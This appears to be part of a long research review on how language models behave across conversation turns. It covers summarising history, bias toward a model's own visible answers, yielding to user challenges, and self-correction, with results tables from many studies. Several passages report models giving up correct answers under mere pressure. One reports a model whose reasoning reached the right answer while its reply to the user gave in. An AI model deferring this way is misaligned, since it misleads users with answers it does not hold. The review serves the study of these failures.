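| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

If the models' own errors had caused the decline, the physicians' answers should have reversed it. Three of the models did worse instead, Claude Haiku improved slightly, and the change for Gemini could be due to chance. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the follow-up questions are simply harder. They calculate the share of the decline due to difficulty by dividing the drop that remains with physicians' answers by the original drop. For GPT-5 this gives

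$$\frac{75.2-50.0}{75.2-59.0}\approx 156\%$$

and the other models range from 66% to 164%. A figure above 100% means that the model's own replies had helped it.

This calculation attributes to difficulty everything that the physicians' answers fail to restore, so it probably overstates the effect of difficulty. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words, while the models' averaged between 227 and 386. A model that has just read several short answers may write a shorter one and leave out a warning that GPT-4o was checking for. But the patients wrote their follow-up questions in response to the physicians, so the physicians' answers should have made the conversation easier to follow. Their small benefit is still good evidence that pollution was not the main problem here.

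The same study found that a wrong reply was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after another wrong reply as after a correct one. Errors could be causing more errors, but the same pattern would appear if some patients' cases were difficult throughout. The results with physicians' answers favor the second explanation for most of the models.

These findings don't carry over directly to the sharded tests. Munnangi and Savage compared first questions with different, later questions, but a sharded conversation ends with the same task as the full instruction, so a difference in task difficulty can't explain a drop in performance.

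### Summaries and rebuilt requests

In the experiment on real chats, one-sentence summaries worked better than any other way of shortening the history and often better than the full history. They also made the typical new reply about 25% shorter. In one coding conversation, the user asked for a new test function. The model wrote it when given summaries, but when given the full history it returned a reworked version of a function from its first reply.

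Summaries did not help when the earlier replies contained a wrong assumption about the task. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested several remedies on all 107 sharded database tasks, not just the difficult ones. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the query in every case.

| What the model received | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| The full history | 56.1% |
| A faithful summary of the history | 53.3% |
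| All the pieces of the request in one message | 63.6% |
| The user's messages without the earlier replies | 69.2% |
| A rebuilt statement of the request | 75.7% |
| The original instruction | 94.4% |

In 340 summaries, the summarizing model never pointed out an error by the assistant, so any wrong assumptions were likely to survive. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proposed condensing the history in the background as a conversation grows. The November study's own version of this method did little better than summarizing. It started condensing so late that it affected only 6 of the 107 conversations, and starting earlier lowered the score to 47.7%. The method may still be useful in much longer conversations.

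A second model rebuilds the request by reading only the user's messages and writing out everything the user currently wants. It then compares the assistant's work with this description. If it finds errors, the software discards the old conversation and gives the assistant a new context containing the description, any work the second model judged correct, and the user's latest message.

Removing the replies closed about a third of the gap between the full history and the original instruction, and rebuilding the request closed about half. Some of the remaining loss seems unrelated to the assistant's replies, since the pieces scored only 63.6% in a single message with no replies. The researchers noticed that the simulated user sometimes distorted or left out details when rewording the pieces, which may be one reason.

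Showing the second model the old replies while it described the request also lowered accuracy, from 80% to 40% on math, from 53% to 11% on Python functions and from 32% to 8% on database queries. These figures come from single runs on 19 to 25 difficult problems per task, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. Asking the second model to rely only on what the user had said did not restore the lost accuracy. But the mediator that Liu and colleagues tested worked fairly well with a similar instruction, so hiding the replies may not always be necessary.

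Some of the improvement from rebuilding came from extra problem-solving. In a larger test with three other models, 47% of the rebuilt math contexts contained the answer, and rebuilding did not improve results on the rest. For Python functions and database queries, the gains remained after the researchers excluded the few contexts that contained the answer.

The benefit for ordinary chats is also unclear. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, usually preferred replies based on a rebuilt request to replies written after simply removing the assistant's turns. But on one set of 51 such pairs, three other judge models all preferred simple removal. In the test with telephone faults, no version of the method did better than leaving the history unchanged.

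### Choosing what to remove

Software could also keep the old replies only when they are likely to help. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide this at each turn from the user's message, the conversation so far and the length of the history. Compared with always using the full history, this didn't make the replies better, but it kept more than 99% of the quality while using 87% as many tokens. The classifier was also only moderately accurate at predicting which version of a reply GPT-5 would prefer.

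Another option is to let users edit the conversation. In the prototype from *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026), a user can ask for a change, such as switching a question about economic output from 2021 to 2022, and a model rewrites the whole conversation to match, including its own earlier replies. Seventeen people, mostly technology professionals, tried the prototype and an ordinary chat on three tasks. They found the prototype clearer and were less inclined to start a new conversation when using it.

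In sample conversations from the tasks, the edited transcripts had half as many turns as the ordinary versions, in which an average of 71.4% of the tokens were obsolete. Barry and Hines measured preferences and length but not whether later answers were more accurate. The model that rewrites the conversation reads all the old replies, so it could carry their mistakes into the new version.

### Telling the model to ignore what came before

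The easiest remedy for a user is to write something like "ignore what we said earlier", but this leaves the old text in the context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared such requests with changes to the context itself. The experiment used seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two tests. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer with increasing insistence over several turns, and the model replied each time. Shnaidman then tried one of several ways to undo the effect of these arguments.

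Shnaidman measured what remained as

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w)-p_{\text{clean}}(w)$$

where $w$ is the wrong answer, $p_{\text{after}}(w)$ is the probability the model gives it after the attempted repair, and $p_{\text{clean}}(w)$ is the probability it gives when the conversation contains only the question. A model counted as recovered on a test if $\Delta$ was within 0.025 of zero and its accuracy and confidence were also close to normal. With seven models and two tests, there were 14 combinations.

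| Attempted repair | Recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| The user admits to having been wrong | 2 |
| A system message warns about the pressure | 2 |
| The model has to check its answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| The software deletes the conversation or cuts out the pressure | 14 |

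The requests did have some effect. On a test of common misconceptions, the pressure raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of giving the wrong answer from its normal 0.10 to 0.93, and asking the model to ignore the pressure brought it back down to 0.11. On a harder test of general knowledge, the same request left the probability at 0.34, compared with a normal 0.08. The perfect score for deletion is unsurprising, because deleting the argument leaves the model with almost the same input as if the argument had never been made.

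Removing only part of the argument reduced its effect but did not eliminate it. In the five combinations where the pressure had the largest lasting effect, the average $\Delta$ was 0.462 when the model saw the whole history with a request to ignore it. The average fell to 0.408 when Shnaidman removed the most insistent turn, to 0.278 when only the weakest pressuring turn remained, and to approximately zero only when Shnaidman removed all the pressuring turns.

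The history in these tests contained both the user's false claims and the model's replies to them. Shnaidman therefore can't tell how much of the remaining effect came from the user's pressure and how much from the model staying consistent with its earlier replies. Larger models may respond better to a request to disregard earlier text.

Models could still recover with the whole history in place if they received better information. When Shnaidman added a passage of trusted evidence to the request to ignore the pressure, average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. But this evidence came from the tests' reference answers, which someone asking a chatbot for the answer wouldn't have.

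## Sticking with a visible answer and giving way to challenge

A model's own earlier answer and someone else's disagreement can pull it in opposite directions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), unlike Shnaidman, varied the two separately in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They found that models rarely change an answer they can see they gave unless something contradicts it, and that models then give the contradiction too much weight.

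The researchers call the first effect choice-supportive bias, meaning that a model is more confident in an answer, and less willing to change it, merely because the answer is visible as its own. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people's tendency to credit an option with more good features because they chose it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models for the bias in this older sense and found that their evaluations could also favor their initial choices.

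### One question, asked twice

Kumaran and colleagues ran their main experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Each question asked for the latitude of a city and offered two options, the correct latitude and a number 50% above or below it. For Ban Pa Sak, for example, the options were 16.8 and 25.3. The model answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly.

A second message then described advice from another language model, supposedly trained on the same data, and gave that model's accuracy, from 50% (chance with two options) to 100%. The researchers made up the adviser and its answer, which was either the same as Gemma's, the opposite or withheld. Gemma then gave a final answer and could change its original one.

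In half of the conditions, Gemma's first answer was still visible in its earlier turn. In the other half, the researchers replaced the letter with "xx" and told Gemma they had done so. Combining these two displays with three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy gave 36 conditions, each with the same 2,000 questions.

The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from its scores for "a" and "b" when it had to choose between them. They converted these scores to probabilities using a temperature of 3.3, the value at which confidence best matched accuracy on 40,000 other questions. The probabilities did not appear in the transcript, so measuring them could not affect the second answer, whereas a person who has just rated their own confidence will remember the rating.

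Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but it changed a hidden one in about 12% of cases (a figure implied by the averages) because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

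### How far confidence should fall

Some changes of mind are reasonable, so Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. Let $p$ be the confidence in the first answer and $q$ the adviser's accuracy. After opposing advice, the confidence should be

$$p'=\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)q}$$

The numerator is the probability that the first answer is right and the adviser wrong. The second term in the denominator is the probability of the reverse. With a confidence of 0.75 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time,

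$$p'=\frac{0.75\times0.3}{0.75\times0.3+0.25\times0.7}=\frac{0.225}{0.400}\approx0.56$$

The ideal reasoner becomes much less sure but keeps its answer. With two options, it should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. If the same adviser had agreed, the reasoner's confidence should have risen to about 0.88.

Gemma switched far too easily when its first answer was hidden. When the adviser was 50% accurate, and so gave no useful information, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. To keep its answer, it needed a confidence of about 0.92 against a 60% accurate adviser and about 0.96 against a 70% accurate one, while an ideal reasoner would need 0.60 and 0.70.

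On average, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount, compared with 1.095 times for supporting advice. In the example above, the ideal drop is 0.19. A drop 2.58 times as large would lower confidence from 0.75 to about 0.27, so the model would favor the other option. When the first answer was visible, the factor for opposing advice was still 2.0 after the researchers corrected for the boost in confidence from seeing that answer.

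Part of the difference between opposing and supporting advice arises because confidence that starts at 0.75 can fall by 0.75 but rise by only 0.25, which leaves less room to overreact to agreement. If Gemma had overweighted all advice from the 70% adviser equally, the factor of 2.58 for opposing advice would imply a factor of about 1.7 for supporting advice. The observed factor for supporting advice was only 1.095, so some of the asymmetry is probably real.

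In the hidden condition, the adviser's answer was the only one in Gemma's context, and nothing there showed that it contradicted another answer. The 85.0% may therefore partly measure a tendency to adopt whichever answer is visible.

To summarize over- and underconfidence, the researchers sorted the cases into groups by ideal confidence and averaged the gap between observed and ideal:

$$\text{score}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{observed}_m-\text{ideal}_m)$$

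Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. A positive score means overconfidence in the first answer.

| Advice | Score, answer hidden | Score, answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposes | −0.300 | 0.086 |

With no advice, Gemma had no new information, so its confidence should have stayed the same. It did when the earlier answer was hidden, but it was 0.210 too high when the answer was visible. With opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was closer to the ideal when the answer was visible, because its bias toward that answer offset its overreaction to the advice. Hiding a model's earlier answer may keep it from favoring that answer too strongly, but may also make it easier to mislead.

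### Whether the answer has to be its own

Gemma might have kept its visible answers by copying them. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a trivial question, which of two two-digit numbers is even, and replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its own answer, so its response still depended on the question. But it kept the wrong answer in the other quarter of cases. And if the 8.8% came entirely from opposing advice, as in the main experiment, Gemma abandoned a correct answer to this trivial question in roughly 26% of the cases where the adviser disagreed.

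In another control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, and the bias vanished. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 33.2% when it was visible, a difference that could easily be chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency rather than from anchoring to any visible answer.

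The wording of the new prompt weakens that conclusion. It described the other model's accuracy as "unknown", while the original prompt gave no such warning about Gemma's own answer, so Gemma may have discounted the answer because of the warning rather than because of who wrote it. A cleaner test would change only the name of the author. The result also fits poorly with Nam and colleagues' finding that a planted wrong answer did about as much harm when it came from the user as when it was in the assistant's turn.

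A third control tested whether the bias arose because models trust text in the context more than facts they have to recall. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so all the necessary information was in the context. Gemma still changed its mind less often when its answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The paper is inconsistent about whether this gap is significantly smaller than the original one, but most of the bias clearly remained.

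### Older and newer models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiment with four other models. For GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, they used answer options that were closer together because GPT-4o found the original questions too easy.

| Model | Changed after opposing advice, hidden | Changed after opposing advice, visible | Overconfidence, visible and no advice | Overweighting of opposing advice, hidden |
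|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.210 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.144 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.136 | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

OpenAI didn't provide output probabilities for o1-preview, and the researchers gave it only 150 questions per condition. The fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, couldn't use the advice sensibly. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

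All of these models are old. The closest newer tests have different designs, but their results are mostly similar. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On a general knowledge test, six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

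The researchers call this ownership bias and suggest showing a model its answer as if the user had written it. This made the models' confidence more accurate, but the test favored that outcome because it covered all four options for every question. Three-quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. In one version of the question, the wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer" along with the label. However, the effect also appeared on school math and open-ended questions.

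Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence models report is more closely related to their commitment to an answer than to its correctness, so higher stated confidence doesn't necessarily mean that a model believes an answer is more likely to be true. Some measured effects of ownership are small. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, had 40 model versions rate the same text, and the ratings were 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed the text to the model itself instead of another model.

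The best evidence on how recent models change their answers comes from Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They gave models short first-person stories and asked whether the action was wrong or acceptable. They first asked each question many times in separate sessions to estimate how often a model would switch if its second answer didn't depend on its first. For example, a model that answers "wrong" in 80% of separate sessions would switch in 80% of the conversations where it first answered "acceptable".

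Models switched much less often than that. In nine recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a one-line verdict without reasons in the history cut the switching rate to 53% of the expected level, and a verdict with reasons cut it to between 37% and 40%. In the example, a model would switch about 42% or 31% of the time, respectively, instead of 80%. So a visible answer still makes newer models less likely to switch, although this experiment doesn't show whether the answer has to be their own.

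Thinking may make models less likely to stick with an earlier conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise conclusions when new facts count against them. It found a significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 comparisons, and several models correctly labeled a new fact as weakening a conclusion but still answered that the conclusion followed. The bias almost disappeared in Qwen3-32B with thinking on. Kumaran and colleagues had found no confirmation bias in Gemma, since it barely overweighted supporting advice, so whether the bias appears seems to depend on the task.

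### Stubborn and easily swayed

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a model that both sticks with a visible answer and gives way to challenge. Without advice, it changed its first answer in 35.2% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 0.7% when it was visible. After a single piece of opposing advice from an unfamiliar source, it changed its answer in 87.9% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 83.8% when it was visible.

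Kumaran and colleagues explain this with two separate mechanisms. Seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence, and any contradiction lowers that confidence too much. Which effect is stronger depends on the model, its initial confidence and whether anyone has objected. A statistical model based on these factors and fitted to Gemma's answers on factual questions also predicted its behavior on school math. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning from human ratings makes models too deferential, but they didn't test this.

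Huang and Zhang's results also support treating sticking with an answer and giving way to challenge as separate. Models were noticeably less likely to change an unchallenged verdict if they had given reasons for it, but when a user disagreed, a model's own reasons reduced the effect of the pressure by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Uncertainty mattered far more. A user who stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently moved models about 40 points more on questions where the models' fresh answers were divided than on questions where those answers all agreed.

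How far a model moves also depends on the form of the objection. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion but by only 4.7 when the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by only 2.9 points in response to the opposite opinion but by 15.2 in response to mild questioning. Across ten models, the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Only Claude Opus 5 was unmoved by the opposite opinion even on questions where it was unsure. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models accept a challenge more readily when it comes with reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

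### "Are you sure?"

A question like "Are you sure?" offers no alternative answer and almost no information. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of question in the FlipFlop experiment, an early large test. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered questions from seven classification tests. A simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, in one of five ways.

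Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. They changed 23.5% of answers when challenged with "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57.3% when challenged with "I don't think so, are you sure?"

Every model was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, yet accuracy still fell. When challenged, a model that is usually right has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. GPT-4, for example, was right 88.4% of the time at first, and it gave up 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, that means losing about 92 of 884 right answers and changing about 35 of 116 wrong ones. Even if all 35 became right, accuracy would drop by almost six points, close to the measured drop of 6.4.

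GPT-4 changed only 12.8% of its answers and Google's PaLM 2 only 10.3%, while Claude 1.3 changed 61.6% and lost 35 points of accuracy. Newer models still differ in how often they change their answers.

### Differences in conversational repair

Linguists use "repair" for the ways people deal with misunderstandings and mistakes in conversation. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) studies how five models respond when a user starts a repair. The study used 2,511 math word problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't, for instance because a necessary number was missing or made no sense.

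After each reply, the user asked one of three questions: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer quoted, or "Shouldn't it be 36?" The right answer was never 36. The table gives the results for the problems that had an answer, with ranges covering the three questions.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | roughly 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | roughly 5–10% |
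| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | at most 62.1% |

GPT-4o kept almost everything, including more than 70% of its wrong answers. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes, but it also gave up at least three in ten of its right answers. It had been right 95% of the time, so the challenges did it far more harm than good. (The paper also gives its accuracy after the challenges as 37%, which doesn't fit these rates. They imply about 62%.)

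The comparison between GPT-4o and Claude is based on very few mistakes. Claude's percentages correspond to 6 to 12 corrections out of about 51 wrong answers, so the evidence that it tends to second-guess answers comes mostly from the problems without an answer.

On the problems with no answer, all five models usually gave a number, and only 18% to 45% of first replies were appropriate. When the user just asked whether Claude was sure, it withdrew between 34% and 46% of its mistaken numbers. When the user suggested 36, Claude withdrew only 13% and gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times. On solvable problems, it had kept 98% of its right answers. This contrast fits the finding that models give way mainly where they are uncertain, although models also have no correct answer to defend on the unanswerable problems.

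### Correcting a mistake or giving in

A model that changes its answer may have found an error or just be giving in. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems to tell the two apart, because they could check whether a change was right and whether the model had redone the calculation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15% of its second replies when it was not challenged. Under most of the polite challenges, that rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84.6% of the replies with new calculations ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without recalculating. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. A single rate of changed answers for each model would not show this difference between the models.

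Space to recalculate seems to matter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the allowed length of a reply determines whether a model responds to a challenge by correcting its answer or by giving in. But recalculating helps only when the answer can be calculated, and a model that doesn't know who won an award can't work it out by trying again. In *Not One Belief* (2026), which used short factual questions, empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones.

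Reasoning before replying doesn't always stop a model from giving in either. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined the point at which Qwen3-32B first gave in to repeated pressure. In about half of these cases, its written reasoning still reached the right answer, and only the reply to the user changed.

Newer models still differ widely in how well they resist challenge. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insists that their own correct engineering solution is wrong. On problems the models could solve themselves, Gemini 4 Argon wrongly rejected the student's solution in 1.6% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.5%. Because this tests how a model judges someone else's work, it provides little evidence about choice-supportive bias.

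Resisting challenges is also a poor goal by itself. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test with images, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims less than any other model but also corrected the fewest of its own mistakes. Grok 4.6 resisted almost as well and corrected many more. In the FlipFlop experiment, further training on artificial conversations reduced Mistral 7B's loss of accuracy by 60%, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to yield can also make it less likely to change a wrong answer when the user supplies real evidence.

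## Asking a model to check its own answer

A user who asks "Are you sure?" hints that something may be wrong. A user or developer can also simply ask the model to review its answer and revise it if necessary. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model has only the question and its own reply to work from.

The word "intrinsic" excludes outside help, such as an error message from running the model's code, a search result that contradicts its answer, or a second model pointing out a mistake. It also excludes being told by someone who knows the right answer that the first attempt was wrong. A model that improves with such help can use feedback, but this doesn't show that it can find its own mistakes.

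### Accuracy before and after a review

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested four models without such help. They asked a question, told the model, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," and then asked it to improve its answer based on the problems it found. For GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, they used a more neutral review request, which said that the answer could be correct or incorrect.

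The questions came from three tests: school math problems, common-sense questions with five options, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 answered all the math and common-sense questions, and the other models answered 200 of each. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that were correct at first, after one review and after two.

| Model | School math | Common sense | HotpotQA |
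|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9, 75.1, 74.7 | 75.8, 38.1, 41.8 | 26, 25, 25 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5, 91.5, 89.0 | 82.0, 79.5, 80.0 | 49, 49, 43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5, 88.0, 90.0 | 84.0, 81.5, 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0, 43.5, 36.5 | 64.0, 37.5, 36.5 | not tested |

Every model was less accurate after reviewing its answers twice than before. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was correct. The wrong options in the common-sense test often have some connection to the question, so a model looking for a problem with its answer can easily find a reason to choose one of them.

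The researchers also argue that a good first prompt should already produce the model's best answer, and that asking for a review can only pull the model away from it. This seems too strong. A review gives the model more tokens to work with, and extra working greatly helped GPT-4 on the questions about primes and flights.

### Why earlier studies had found gains

Two earlier studies, one led by Geunwoo Kim and the other by Noah Shinn, had reported large improvements from self-correction. In both, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. If the first answer was right, the model never reviewed it, so it could not change it to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

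Random guessing would have done nearly as well for GPT-3.5. A program that replaces each wrong answer with a random pick from the four remaining options, then picks from the last three if it is wrong again, will correct half of the wrong answers on average. GPT-3.5 first answered 24.2% of the questions wrong, so guessing would have raised its accuracy to 87.9%. GPT-4, which was more inclined to keep its first answers, reached only 85.5% with this help, while guessing would have brought it to 91%.

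Other gains from self-review came from a poor first prompt. In one earlier test, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly tell it to use all of them. The review then pointed out the missing words. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues found that reviewing raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words in its first answer, and a review lowered this to 75.1%.

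Reviewing an answer also takes extra computation, which a developer could use for fresh attempts instead. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to the math problems, using nine replies per problem in total, accuracy was 83.0%. Taking the most common answer from nine independent replies gave 88.2%.

In a wider survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same problems in much of the research. They argue that a fair test has to start from the best answer the model can give. If the model can use a search engine during the review, for example, it should also have one for its first answer. By this standard, they found no major study that showed successful self-correction on general tasks through prompting alone. They did find broad agreement that models can improve their answers with reliable outside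 feedback, such as the result of running their code.

Kamoi and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding the mistake, not repairing it. They therefore expect self-correction to work where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. If it has to combine four numbers to make 24, it only has to do the arithmetic to check its answer.

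Later evidence partly supports this view. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a small Qwen3 model could sometimes identify the exact step where researchers had planted an error in simple arithmetic or an equation. But in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), models were less likely to fix an answer when told which step they had identified as wrong. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its mistakes without these hints and 15.5% with them. A Claude model corrected 29.1% without hints and 12.8% with them. When asked directly, it had detected only 10.1% of its mistakes, so models can evidently fix some mistakes without first identifying them, perhaps by solving the problem again.

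### Fixed and spoiled answers

A review improves accuracy only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Let $A$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after the review is

$$A' = A + (1-A)f - As$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. If it then reviews them, fixing 30% of the wrong answers and spoiling 10% of the right ones, it fixes six and spoils eight, so accuracy falls to 78%. To break even, the model has to fix wrong answers at 80 / 20 = 4 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If 95 of the 100 answers are right, the required ratio is 19.

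This makes it harder for self-correction to raise accuracy as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the most accurate model, a DeepSeek model, was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7% of its mistakes. That adds one right answer per 100 questions, and the gain would disappear if the model also changed about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. It also corrected a smaller share of its mistakes than the two weaker models did. The paper suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix, though a model with 94% accuracy makes few mistakes to base a comparison on.

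### A neutral request

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) attributes the losses to the wording of the review request and to a temperature above zero. When GPT-3.5 was asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, it correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that snakes also live elsewhere and switched to "tropical forest". When the researchers instead asked it to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer, it kept "field".

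They compared three review requests at temperature 0. One was the request to find problems, another asked whether the answer was correct and where any mistake lay, and the neutral one avoided words such as "problem" and "incorrect". For GPT-3.5 and the 1,221 common-sense questions, of which it first answered 927 correctly, the counts were:

| Request | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers changed to another wrong answer |
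|---|---|---|---|
| Find problems | 32 | 149 | 43 |
| Is it correct? | 16 | 57 | 39 |
| Neutral | 12 | 11 | 17 |

Even when told to find problems, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, changing 26% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. With the neutral request it was far more selective, changing 10% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. But it changed so few answers that the net gain was one correct answer across 1,221 questions.

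Across all the tests, the neutral request raised the average accuracy of four models by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. This contradicts the claim that self-correction always does harm, but the gain is small for a procedure that requires two extra replies. The neutral request also didn't always do better than the request to find problems. On school math, the request to find problems led GPT-3.5 to fix 17 answers and spoil 9, a net gain of 8, while the neutral request led it to fix 4 and spoil none. The two requests also differed in more than the negative wording, because the neutral one said "the response above" instead of "your previous answer".

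The argument about temperature is that randomness makes a model change its verdict for no good reason, and that random changes hurt a model that is usually right. If a question has $k$ options and the model replaces a share $h$ of its answers at random with a different option, its accuracy becomes

$$A' = A - hA + \frac{h(1-A)}{k-1}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with five options each, gets 80 right, and then changes ten answers at random. On average, it would lose eight right answers and gain 0.5. With $k$ options per question, random changes lower accuracy on average whenever it starts above $1/k$, the accuracy of guessing.

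In the experiments, temperature affected accuracy less than the wording of the request did. With the neutral request, GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions rose by 0.08 points at temperature 0 and fell by 1.89 points at temperature 1. With the request to find problems, it fell by more than seven points even at temperature 0. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature 0, so temperature can't explain the drops in accuracy they found for those models either.

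GPT-4 was less sensitive to temperature than GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the order of the reviews, since GPT-4 tended to give its reasons before its verdict, while GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict first. This resembles the explanation for snowballing, in which an early "Yes" or "No" determines the reasoning that follows. When GPT-3.5 answered common-sense questions without reasoning, its accuracy was 75.35%. A review that began with the verdict lowered this to 74.77%, and one that began with the reasons raised it to 75.92%, a change of seven questions in each case.

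### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Developers can also train models to correct themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of corrections, then developed a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe. The model solved each math problem, read an instruction to correct any error, and solved the problem again. The table gives percentages of all test problems.

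| Training | Right at first | Right after review | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right solutions left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

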